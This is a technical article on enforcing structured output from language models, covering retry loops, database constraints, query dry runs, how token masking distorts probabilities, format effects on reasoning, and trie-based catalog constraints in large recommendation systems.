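GPT-5 nano failed on 14% of schemas at the first try. If the tries were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 schemas (0.14⁶) would still fail after six, but 6% did. Retries help less than independence would predict because some inputs are harder than others. If input i fails with probability pᵢ on each try, the failure rate after n tries is the average of pᵢⁿ. This is never smaller than the nth power of the average pᵢ, and is much larger when a few inputs fail almost every time. For example, if 6% of the schemas always fail and the other 94% fail 8.5% of the time, the failure rate is 14% after one try, 6.7% after two and 6% after six, which fits the published figures. In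 that case, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first retry.

A model that misreads an ambiguous abbreviation in a prescription will probably misread it again on a retry, and if the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives essentially the same answer. A deployer should therefore measure the failure rate after retries on its own data rather than calculate it from the first-try rate.

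The loop also keeps the first output that passes, even if it is wrong. When the validator reports that AB-875 is not on the formulary, the model may switch to AB-500, which is wrong for a child. But unlike constrained decoding, the loop leaves a rejected attempt that the hospital can log.

The provider enforces the part of the schema it supports, and the deployer's validator then checks the output against the complete schema.

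### Rules that need more than a schema

A full validator still checks only the rules written in the schema, and many business rules can't be written in one. Standard JSON Schema has no keyword for "the end date must come after the start date" or "the total must equal the sum of the lines". A schema could list every permitted pair of dates, but a single year has 66,430 pairs in which the second date is later, far more than OpenAI's cap allows. Listing totals would be even less practical, because every combination of prices has its own correct sum.

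A few lines of ordinary code handle both:

```
if order.end_date <= order.start_date:
    errors.append("end_date must be after start_date")
if sum(line.price for line in order.lines) != order.total:
    errors.append("total must equal the sum of the line prices")
```

The software can feed these messages into the same retry loop. This is fairly safe for the dates but less safe for the total. The message shows that the numbers don't match but not which one is wrong, so the model might change a correct price to make the sum work. It is better to leave the total out of the schema and calculate it in code.

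Other rules depend on the request. One of Chavan's tasks required two actions, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, produced only the search, with or without constraints, and this output was valid because the schema required only at least one action. A minimum of two would have caught the omission, but software can set that minimum only if the task's requirements are already known. A different model produced both actions, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

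Checks against live records can go out of date. An enum shows only that a product number existed when the deployer built the list. A lookup after generation is more recent, but the record can still change between the lookup and the order. If one pack of AB-250 is left and two orders arrive together, both lookups can find it in stock, so both orders pass and the pharmacy promises the same pack twice.

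Databases solved this long before language models, with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The hospital's might look like this:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE stock SET packs = packs - 1 WHERE drug = 'AB-250';
INSERT INTO orders (drug, packs) VALUES ('AB-250', 1);
COMMIT;
```

The stock table has a rule that "packs" can't fall below zero, and the orders table has a rule that "drug" must appear in the formulary, like the product number in the PostgreSQL example at the start. The database makes the second order wait until the first has finished. The second order's subtraction would then take the stock to minus one, so the database rejects it and undoes the rest of the transaction. This happens whatever the model wrote, and even if an earlier check had a bug, provided that the model's software has no other way to write to these tables.

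A database constraint on a row can compare two dates in that row, but checking a total over many rows usually needs a trigger, a small program that the database runs at each change. The database also reports errors very late, when the customer may already have seen a confirmation on the screen, so constraints work best as a final check after the earlier ones.

### Trying a query before running it

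Models also write database queries, usually in SQL, the standard language for them. A grammar can make the SQL well-formed, but a query that names a missing column is still useless. Most databases have a command called EXPLAIN, which works out how the database would run a query without running it. To do so the database has to find every table and column in the query, so EXPLAIN fails if one of them doesn't exist. (In many systems the variant EXPLAIN ANALYZE does run the query, which defeats the purpose here.)

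LinkedIn uses this check in SQL Bot, an assistant that lets its product managers, engineers and operations staff ask questions about company data in plain language. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes how the system uses table documentation, logs of past queries, code and wiki pages to choose tables and write the query. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the software then verifies that the tables and fields exist and runs EXPLAIN to find further errors. It passes any errors to a second model, which can look up additional tables and fields before correcting the query.

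LinkedIn's team found that validators work best when they have information that the query's writer lacked. This is a good argument for dry runs in general, because the database has the current list of columns, while a model rereading its own query has no new information. Pinterest runs a similar loop with a limited number of retries, and sysdesign-wiki's *EXPLAIN-before-EXECUTE validation* adds that Pinterest caps the number of rows a query can return even after it passes.

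A dry run with EXPLAIN checks names and types but not values, so a search for "completed" orders would pass even if the database only uses "fulfilled". To catch this, the software has to compare the value with those in the column, or at least treat an unexpected empty result as a possible mistake.

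## Does restricting the output make the answers worse?

Constrained decoding removes invalid answers, but it can also change which valid answer the model gives. When a model picks a code from a list, the evidence mostly shows no loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain. Losses appear when a model has to work out a problem inside a rigid format, and they are largest for small models.

### Masking does not pick the best valid answer

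Suppose a model is about to write a formulary code. It gives AB a probability of 0.6 and CD a probability of 0.4. After AB, the probabilities are 0.1 for -250, 0.1 for -500 and 0.8 for -875. After CD, they are 0.5 for -250 and 0.5 for -500. The table compares masking with conditioning on validity, which scales up the probabilities of the valid codes, in their original proportions, until they add to 1.

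| Code | Writing freely | Masking | Conditioning on validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB-250 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.115 |
| AB-500 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.115 |
| AB-875 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| CD-250 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.385 |
| CD-500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.385 |

Masking produces an AB code 60% of the time, while conditioning produces one only 23% of the time. The mask keeps AB's probability at 0.6 because some valid codes begin with AB, even though the model would usually continue it to a code that doesn't exist. When the mask then blocks -875, all of its probability goes to the other AB strengths and none to CD, which makes AB-250 five times as likely as before. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general effect, in which masking commits to a beginning and so amplifies outputs that had a low probability under the model. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't help either, since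 the software would pick AB first and end up with a code of probability 0.06 when codes of probability 0.20 were available.

The exact correction needs one more quantity. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text x, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that conditioning on validity gives the next token v the probability

P(v | x, valid) = P(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x)

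where xv is the text with v added. In the example, h is 0.2 after AB, 1 after CD and 0.52 at the start, so AB gets 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23. Masking in effect treats h as 1 for every legal beginning. Computing h properly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is out of reach for most real grammars.

The distortion can be much larger than in the example above. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 can only continue with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, and a model with no preference should write each of them 1/17 of the time. Masking writes 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the rest must then be 0 too. With twenty digits, masking would still write all zeros half the time, when the right share is about one in 524,000.

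AB-875 was by far the model's most likely code, and the doctor may have prescribed 875 mg. If so, neither method gives the right code. Masking would usually give the wrong strength of the right drug, and conditioning would usually give a different drug, which is arguably worse. The hospital needs to know that the mask removed 80% of the probability after AB. A deployer that runs its own engine could log that figure and send orders where it is high to a pharmacist.

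### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without restrictions until an output passes. This is the retry loop without error messages. The accepted outputs follow the conditional distribution exactly, as long as the loop doesn't run out of tries. The example would need about two tries per order (1/0.52). Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that in many structured domains fewer than 1% of unrestricted outputs are valid, which makes plain rejection sampling too slow to be practical there.

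Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates h from the samples it has already drawn. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts out like masking. Each sample then reveals some blocked continuations, and ASAp subtracts their probability from the beginnings that led to them. One sample that reaches AB would lower the estimate of its h from 1 to 0.2. Real grammars have far more branches, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

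Parys and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method stores in a trie every invalid continuation it has encountered and never samples it again, but it still rejects invalid outputs, so its samples are exact from the first one. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,034 questions that the model had to turn into SQL. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 52.5% with masking to 57.8%, with an average of 1.11 samples per query. Plain rejection sampling was about as accurate but needed 2.06 samples.

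The method works badly when an error appears late in the output. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a huge number of wrong beginnings. In one test of generating valid database test files, no exact method produced 100 valid samples in 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models.

Sequential Monte Carlo builds several partial outputs at once. At each step it weights each one by the share of probability that the mask kept, then tends to drop those with low weights and copy those with high weights. Suppose that six of ten partial orders start with AB and four with CD. Each AB order gets a weight of 0.2 and each CD order gets a weight of 1, so AB's share falls from 60% to the correct 23% (1.2 out of 5.2).

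Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues measured the benefit of this, also with Llama 3.1 8B models, in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025). The third column shows results for a version with five partial outputs.

| Task | No constraint | Token-by-token constraint | Sequential Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to SQL | 53.0%, 0.8 s | 56.9%, 1.1 s | 60.8%, 5.3 s |
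| JSON that fits a schema | 68.3%, 2.4 s | 78.1%, 3.8 s | 90.3%, 10.5 s |
| Stating a goal in a planning language | 3.2%, 1.1 s | 18.0%, 0.8 s | 52.8%, 2.6 s |
| Matching a text pattern | 57.0%, 0.1 s | 99.3%, 0.1 s | 99.0%, 0.4 s |

The JSON row overstates the benefit for a deployer with a good engine. The checker in that test caught only some schema violations before the end of the output, so the token-by-token method could still produce invalid JSON. Where the checker was exact, as in the pattern task, the correction did not improve the results. For SQL, the much cruder method of writing ten queries freely and discarding the invalid ones came close, reaching 60.0% in about half the time. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) add in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that the number of samples sequential Monte Carlo needs can grow exponentially, and that after a few steps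 a handful of partial outputs may carry nearly all the weight.

Another option is to correct the problem once, in training. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the grammar while the model generates and rewards good complete outputs, so that the model can learn which permitted beginnings lead to them. This requires access to the model's weights. A retry loop is more practical for a deployer that rents a model, though even that is probably unnecessary with a list of four codes.

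### What step-by-step constraints cost a search engine

The distortion matters more when the list is long and the model wasn't trained on it. In generative retrieval, a model answers a search by generating the identifiers of documents or products, and a mask restricts it to identifiers that exist. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how well even a perfect model could retrieve documents under such a mask. Their hypothetical model scores the relevance of every possible document exactly, but isn't given the list of documents in the collection. Each possible document is in the collection with probability p.

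They measured the error at the first token by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. For a large vocabulary, the error is at least about

0.05 · A / p

where A measures how concentrated relevance is within each branch, meaning the set of documents whose identifiers start with the same token. If relevance is spread evenly, the error shrinks quickly as the collection grows, because every branch then holds about its fair share of real documents. If relevance sits on a few documents, it stays large. The formulary example is of this second kind: nearly all the probability after AB was on one code, and the hospital doesn't stock it.

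Wu and colleagues point out that this error disappears if the deployer trains the model on the same collection that it searches. A shop whose stock changes daily can't keep the two exactly matched.

Their other result concerns beam search, which keeps the most probable beginnings at each step and drops the rest. Beam search ranks a beginning by the total probability of everything under it, so many mediocre documents can outrank a single excellent one. Wu and colleagues prove that in some cases the top branch is almost certainly right, yet the search loses about half of the relevant branches. On a collection of 8.8 million web passages, with the 50 best counted as relevant, the top-ranked branch held a relevant passage for 70% to 91% of queries, but the search kept only 54% to 68% of the relevant branches. These figures treat another model's relevance scores as the truth, so they are only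 a rough check of the theory. Losing branches matters much more for a shop that wants to show twenty products than for a pharmacy that needs one code.

### The dispute over reasoning

A separate concern is that a fixed output format makes models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argued this from tests on models that are now old. On school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with a given schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's score did not fall. OpenAI's JSON mode also did badly on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response and so answered before reasoning.

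In November 2024, .txt, which develops Outlines and so has a stake, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, a schema or JSON. Kurt also criticized the use of a second AI model to extract answers from free text. On one set of recorded answers, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the AI extractor and 61% with a more flexible pattern, so the score depended heavily on the extraction method.

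The table shows Kurt's rerun with matching prompts and the original team's test of OpenAI's Structured Outputs. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without the enforced structure and then with it.

| Task | Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Kurt, Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School math | 94.6 / 91.7 | 77 / 78 |
| Last letters | 83.1 / 86.1 | 73 / 77 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 / 81.8 | 41 / 44 |

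The results don't really support Kurt's conclusion that structure improves performance. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point gain is only six questions, and Kurt reran only one of the original five models. The rerun is good evidence that the prompts caused the dramatic losses, but weak evidence of a gain. Even the original team's figures for GPT-4o mini show only small differences in both directions.

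Both sides agree that restricting the output can work well for classification, which is closer to choosing a drug code. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode was competitive there and sometimes better, most clearly when Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 possible diseases. They suspect that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes.

### Separating the request from the mask

Later studies measured the two causes separately. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on the same problems in math, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% with no format, 57.3% with a request for a format, and 55.7% with the same request and a mask. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and better instructions and examples didn't remove that loss.

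Some cases were worse than that average. When the models wrote their math solutions in JSON, the mask added 6 to 11 points to the loss for three of the six. SmolLM3, the smallest, lost 12 points from the request alone and 23 with the mask. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). These models may need to write down intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software.

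Enforcing a format mostly did not hurt the newer closed models in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher with enforced JSON than without any format. GPT-5.4 nano also coped with JSON, but when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, its math score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. They guess that OpenAI had trained it only for JSON. All of these are the cheaper models in their families, and stronger ones have come out since. A deployer with an unusual format should still test for this problem, because the placeholder answers were valid XML and a format check would not catch them.

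Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask on the final answer can't hurt at all if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer is allowed. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the shares of probability that the mask leaves at each step on the way to the right answer. Then

P(right answer, masked) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. In the formulary example, CD-250 stays at 0.20 and AB-250 rises from 0.06 to 0.30. Masking may raise the wrong drug's probability more than the right one's, but it never makes a permitted right answer less likely. If the right answer is AB-875, which the mask blocks, the assumption fails and the probability of the right answer drops from 0.48 to zero.

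Their experiments with eleven open models agree with the proof. With the same prompt and format, masking matched or beat free writing. Enforcing only the format helped a little, and restricting the content of the answer, for example to exactly four letters, helped more, by up to 17.4%. Most of those tests used the last-letter puzzle and an extended version of it, so the size of the gain may not carry over to drug codes.

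Lee and colleagues tested something different, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the extra losses they measured. In *The Format Tax*, the mask also covered the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for a right answer inside broken JSON, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong if software couldn't extract it. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is more relevant to a hospital whose system rejects broken orders.

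In their August 2026 work on parser stacks, Li and colleagues showed what a schema adds beyond valid JSON. They gave three tiny models 99 tasks, each with its own schema, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected record exactly. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model | No grammar | General JSON grammar | Grammar from the task's schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
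| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 28.3 | 29.3 | 56.6 |

The general grammar, which guarantees only valid JSON, fixed at most one task per model. The grammar built from the organization's own schema fixed between 3 and 28, presumably because it also dictates the field names and types that these models got wrong. Larger models have less to gain because they make fewer such mistakes. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in programming tasks, where a well-matched constraint helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

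### Reasoning first, constraint afterwards

The common remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the constraint only to the final answer. There are several ways to do it:

- Put a free-text "reason" field before the "answer" field in the schema. This is the cheapest way, but the reasoning still has to fit inside a JSON string.
- Make two calls. The first solves the problem in plain text, and the second copies the answer into the schema.
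- Use a model with a thinking mode, which writes hidden reasoning before its visible output.
- Switch the mask on partway through a single output, when the model produces a token that marks the end of its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues compared the second and third options with a single constrained or unconstrained pass on their six open models. Two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but lowered it in 11 comparisons. Two calls roughly double the number of tokens, while the switch added fewer than 15 tokens in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

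Including a reason field in the JSON gave less predictable results. On the last-letter puzzle, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6% with the reason field and 86.9% with two calls. Across differently worded prompts, its scores had a spread of 28 points with the field and under 3 points with two calls. Qwen3-8B, however, did better with the reason field (78.4%) than with two calls (72.4%).

Models can do much worse on hard problems when they have no room to reason before answering. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on difficult math. It scored about 60% when it could reason in plain text and 51% in JSON mode, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers forced it to answer with a function call, it wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first, and scored 10%. A deployer might easily force a call like this to ensure that every request produces an order.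 This would probably do no harm when the model only has to copy "AB, 250 mg" into a code, but it could cause errors when the model has to calculate a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function.

Having the model reason first also lets the hospital check the order against the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 875 mg and the order contains AB-500, a few lines of code can detect the mismatch and hold the order for a pharmacist.

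## How can a catalog with millions of items be enforced?

A hospital can list its four drug codes in an enum, but large retailers have far too many products for that. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enum values per schema. Uber Eats has about a million store identifiers and ten million item identifiers. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of billions of products from millions of merchants.

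A deployer that runs its own model doesn't face that limit, but ordinary grammar engines can't handle such a catalog either. In their LEGIT study of Uber's food search engine, Fang and colleagues tried three ways of giving an engine the catalog. An exact grammar needed about ten million rules, and compiling it exhausted the available memory and time. A shorter grammar, with one list of codes for each position in an identifier, compiled and ran fast, but it accepted every combination of those codes. For menu items, that meant about 6 × 10^17 combinations, nearly all of which match no real item. A program that checked each step in Python was exact but about 100 times slower.

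In the hospital example, the shorter grammar corresponds to the pattern `(AB|CD)-(250|500)`. That pattern happens to match the formulary exactly, but it would still allow CD-500 if the hospital stopped stocking it.

### Storing the catalog as a trie

The usual solution is a trie, the tree of shared beginnings in which llguidance keeps the model's vocabulary. Here the trie holds the catalog instead. For the formulary it looks like this, with each complete code numbered as a leaf:

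```
start
├── AB-
│   ├── 250    leaf 0
│   └── 500    leaf 1
└── CD-
    ├── 250    leaf 2
    └── 500    leaf 3
```

At each step, the software finds the point in the trie that matches the identifier so far, and the mask allows only the tokens on the branches directly below it. After "AB-", those tokens are 250 and 500. The software can ignore the rest of the catalog. Even in the Uber Eats tries, a branching point has only tens of branches on average. The deployer can add or remove a product by changing the trie, without changing the model.

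### Semantic IDs

A trie can hold product names or stock numbers, but neither suits a large catalog well. Names are long, and two products can have the same one. Stock numbers are usually arbitrary, so learning who buys item 40817 teaches a model nothing about item 40818. Many large systems therefore use Semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes computed from an item's content. Similar items tend to get IDs with the same beginning.

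The method, as Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, explain it, starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item so that similar items have similar numbers. The software approximates this list in stages. At each stage it picks the nearest entry from a fixed table, the codebook for that stage, and subtracts it:

r₁ = the embedding, and r_(d+1) = r_d − (the entry chosen at stage d)

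The ID consists of the positions of the chosen entries in their codebooks. Suppose an embedding is the single number 47. The first codebook contains 10, 40 and 70, so the software picks entry 2 (40), which leaves 7. The second codebook contains −8, 0 and 8, so it picks entry 3 (8), and the ID is 2-3. An item at 33 would share the first code and get the ID 2-1.

Real embeddings are much longer. Shopify's have 768 numbers, and its IDs have three codes with 8,192 possible values each. The model needs 24,576 new tokens for these codes, which can form about 550 billion different IDs.

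Models are much more accurate when similar items have similar codes. In *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*, De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues at Spotify (2026) broke this link by shuffling the codes among the items. The model's top ten results then included the right item about 60% less often.

### When several items share an identifier

In the toy example, an item at 46 would also get the ID 2-3. *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026) defines a collision as two different items with the same ID, and the collision rate as the percentage of items that share their ID with at least one other. Collisions are common in large catalogs. Shopify has 30.4% as many distinct IDs as products, so each ID covers 3.3 products on average. At Uber Eats, about ten menu items share each item ID.

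A mask over these IDs guarantees that the model generates the ID of a group with at least one real item, but it doesn't determine which item the customer sees. *Gryphon* (2026) points out that the model gives all items in a group the same score, so the score can't rank them. Other software has to choose. Shopify's search shows the eligible product with the best quality score, which combines ratings, popularity, brand and the shop's sales. Spotify's system takes the most popular item, though a random choice gave about the same accuracy.

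Longer IDs reduce collisions. In tests on beauty products, *RAGR* (2026) cut the collision rate from 1.21% to 0.09% by adding a fourth code, but found that fewer collisions do not necessarily mean better recommendations. Kangaspunta and colleagues compared two ways of computing IDs of the same length, and the one that produced fewer distinct IDs (35.3% against 69.1%) scored higher for search relevance (0.380 against 0.352). A deployer can also append an extra token to separate items that share an ID. *Gryphon* argues that this suits a fixed catalog much better than a changing one, where the set of extra tokens would have to keep growing.

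Collisions are far more dangerous in a pharmacy, because the items most likely to collide are the most similar ones, such as two strengths of the same drug, which a pharmacist most needs to keep apart. A hospital should put exact drug codes in its trie, which is easy because even several thousand codes make a small trie.

### Four rules for a page of search results

Uber's model doesn't name one item at a time. When somebody searches for "pizza", it writes a page of twenty stores with about five menu items under each. The page has to follow four rules:

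1. The catalog contains all the stores and items on the page.
2. Each store delivers to the customer and sells the items listed under it.
3. The page never repeats a store, and no store's list repeats an item.
4. The page has at most one store from each chain.

The first rule is the same for every search. The second depends on the customer, and the others depend on what the model has already written. The mask can therefore change each time the model finishes writing a store or an item, so it cannot be compiled in advance.

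Fang and colleagues enforce the rules with two tries and three indexes, which they build before any search arrives.

| Structure | What it holds | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store trie | The IDs of about a million stores | 1 |
| Item trie | The IDs of about ten million menu items | 1 |
| Delivery index | For each cell of a map grid, the stores that deliver there | 2 |
| Menu index | For each store, its items | 2 |
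| Chain index | For each store, its chain and the chain's other stores | 4 |

The software also keeps a list of the entries the page can no longer use. When the model writes a store, the software adds that store and the rest of its chain to the list. It keeps a similar list of items for each store.

### The test for each branch

During generation, the software has to decide for each branch of the trie whether any usable entry lies below it. Checking every entry would take too long near the top of the trie, where a single branch can lead to many thousands of stores. Fang and colleagues avoid this by numbering the leaves from left to right, so that the leaves below any branch form an unbroken range. Let E be the sorted list of eligible leaves and S the sorted list of those in E that the page has already used or ruled out. A branch whose leaves run from lo to hi − 1 is legal if

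(number of leaves in E from lo to hi − 1) > (number of leaves in S from lo to hi − 1)

Because the lists are sorted, the software can get each count with two binary searches, which find a place in a list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

Suppose only AB-250 and CD-500 are in stock at the hospital, so E = {0, 3}. The order already contains CD-500 and may list each code only once, so S = {3}. The model is about to write the next code.

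| Branch | Leaves below it | Eligible | Blocked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB- | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | Allowed |
| CD- | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Masked |

The mask blocks the whole CD branch, although CD-500 is in stock. If the software had counted only eligible leaves, the model could have written "CD-" and then had no legal way to continue. After "AB-", the same test allows 250 and masks 500, because leaf 1 is not in E.

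Before the model starts a new entry, the software runs the test at the top of the trie. If nothing usable remains, the software masks the marker that opens an entry, so the model never begins an identifier it can't finish.

This scheme has one gap, which arises when several stores or items share an ID. The test allows the ID if any of them is eligible, so the software that turns the ID back into a store must also pick an eligible one. The study didn't check that step.

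### What went wrong without the catalog

Fang and colleagues removed parts of the constraint and examined the resulting pages to see what each part contributes. The times are for a direct implementation on a GPU handling only one or two searches at once.

| Removed | Time per token | Effect on the pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.2 ms | No invalid entries |
| Delivery and menu indexes | 8.9 ms | 99.7% of stores don't deliver to the customer; all items are off the menu |
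| List of used entries | 7.6 ms | 82.5% of stores are repeats |
| Tries, indexes and list of used entries | 3.7 ms | None of the stores exist |
| The page grammar as well | 2.1 ms | Software can't read the pages |

Without the tries and indexes, the pages would still have passed a format check, but customers could not have ordered from any of the stores. Invented IDs rarely match each other, so only 0.3% of these pages repeated a store, and a check for repeats would have missed almost all of them.

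The pages without the delivery and menu indexes show real stores, but nearly all of them are ineligible for the customer who searched. A deployer that enforces only a fixed list of real stores would get this result.

With the full system in place, the researchers checked 2.4 million stores and 11.9 million items against the catalog, using code written separately from the decoder. They found no violations of the first three rules. The same check flagged 23,937 of 24,000 stores on pages made without the location filter, so it can detect errors. It didn't cover the chain rule because the chain data were incomplete, and the researchers didn't measure whether customers would like the results.

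### The cost of looking things up

The direct implementation made each token about 5 times as slow as unconstrained generation. The trie arithmetic is not to blame, since in all 36 implementations that the team tested the GPU's compute units were active at most 5.4% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe the time per step as roughly

G · k + (the work of reading the branches)

where G is the number of groups of sequences that need different masks, and k is the time it takes to start a small GPU program and wait for its result. With many short programs, the waiting dominates.

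The fastest version walks the trie on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, then sends all the lists of legal tokens to the GPU in one transfer. This reduced generation time to about 1.7 times that of unconstrained generation. This estimate combines separate sets of runs, and the model had only 0.6 billion parameters. The benchmark pages also had twice as many stores as production pages.

At YouTube, Su and colleagues did the opposite and moved the trie onto the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. Their method, STATIC, treats the trie as a table with a row for each point in the trie and a column for each token. Almost all cells are empty, so the software stores only the filled ones, in three lists. For the formulary, counting from 0, these would be:

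| List | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| start | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| token | AB-, CD-, 250, 500, 250, 500 |
| next | point 1, point 2, leaf 0, leaf 1, leaf 2, leaf 3 |

Point 0 is the beginning, point 1 comes after "AB-" and point 2 comes after "CD-". To find the legal tokens at point 2, the software reads positions 2 and 3 of the start list, which contain 4 and 6. The legal tokens are therefore entries 4 and 5 of the token list, 250 and 500. These entries are side by side in memory, which suits accelerators much better than following links. At each level of the trie, the software also reads the same number of entries for every point and discards the surplus, so the accelerator can process all candidates in lockstep.

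Su and colleagues used STATIC to restrict recommendations to about 20 million videos from the past seven days. It added 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the model's running time, while an ordinary trie on the CPU added 31.3 milliseconds and an exact method based on binary search added 34.1 milliseconds. STATIC needs about 90 megabytes of memory per million videos, so the whole list takes up less than 2 gigabytes.

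YouTube's result is consistent with Uber's finding that the CPU was faster, because the two systems differ. YouTube's list was the same for every viewer, and its model compared 70 candidate beginnings at once for an ID of only eight codes, which gives an accelerator a lot of work to run in parallel. A typical Uber page is 843 tokens long, with three candidates, and the set of legal entries shrinks as the page grows. The accelerator also had to wait for YouTube's CPU trie at every step, whereas Uber's fastest version avoids most of that waiting.

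In a live test on YouTube, every recommendation from the constrained model met the seven-day rule. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%, and the click-through rate rose by 0.15%. Su and colleagues warn that filtering the output afterwards, though simpler, may leave nothing to show, because the model may recommend only old videos.

Shopify's search model saves time by predicting all three codes at once, independently of one another. A catalog index then keeps only the combinations that belong to eligible products. According to Kangaspunta and colleagues, this roughly halved the median response time but lowered search relevance from 0.308 to 0.280. Adding a small model that re-scores 250 candidates raised relevance to 0.337.

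### A valid item may not be the best one

Restricting the model to real items doesn't ensure that the search finds the best ones. Beam search can drop the beginning of a better item's ID, as Wu and colleagues showed, and you can't tell from its output that this has happened. In *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations*, Chaudhari (2026) proposes a way for Etsy, an online marketplace, to detect such mistakes.

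The method works because the probability of a branch is the sum of the probabilities of the items below it. Suppose the software must find the ten most probable items according to the model. It starts from a draft, such as a list computed earlier for the same customer. If the tenth most probable item found so far has a probability of 0.04, and no unexplored branch has a probability above 0.04, then no unexplored item can be more probable, and the list is provably the model's top ten. Otherwise the software explores only the branches above that threshold. A poor draft makes the search slower but, given enough memory, no less accurate. The model's most probable items may still not be the ones the customer wants.

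### Item codes inside ordinary text

A shopping assistant has to write sentences as well as item codes, and a catalog mask over the whole output would block the sentences. De Nadai and colleagues solved this at Spotify by applying the mask only inside item spans. To mention an item, the model writes an opening marker, the four codes of the item's ID, and a closing marker. Between the markers, a trie allows only IDs from a catalog of more than 10 million items. Elsewhere, the model can write any text or open a new span, but it can't write item codes.

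Even without the mask, Spotify's model generated valid IDs 98% of the time, whereas Uber's model never generated a real store's ID without its tries. The difference is probably due in part to the share of possible IDs that are real. For most item types, Spotify's IDs have about 4.3 billion combinations, perhaps a few hundred for every item, whereas at Uber only one combination in 10^10 is real. Spotify's system also kept the most probable IDs, while Uber's sampled. Removing Spotify's mask left one ID in fifty invalid, lowered the top-ten hit rate by 1.8%, and cut response time by only 2.9%, so there is little reason to go without it.

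The mask has no effect on what the model writes about an item. De Nadai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the model's explanations of its podcast recommendations from 0 to 5. The explanations averaged 3.28 for faithfulness to the episode and 2.79 for faithfulness to the listener's history. These grades are rough because the grader was a small 2024 model, but they suggest that the model quite often gives an untrue reason for recommending a real episode.

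### Adding new entries

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, recommends whole categories such as apples or snacks, and its trie holds their names. *GrocLM* (Zhong, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the trie allows only the tokens "Eye" and "Steak" after "Pork Rib". The trie also prevents near misses, such as "snack" when the category is "snacks". In offline tests on data with 4,904 categories, removing the trie and its search reduced accuracy to practically zero.

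In production, the software loads a separate trie for each customer, made up of only the categories that customer has bought before. With this constraint, customers added 7.5% more products to their carts per recommendation shown than with Instacart's existing model. Without it, the same new model did 5.1% worse than the existing one, mainly because it repeated or invented categories. I know of few live results that show the value of a mask so directly.

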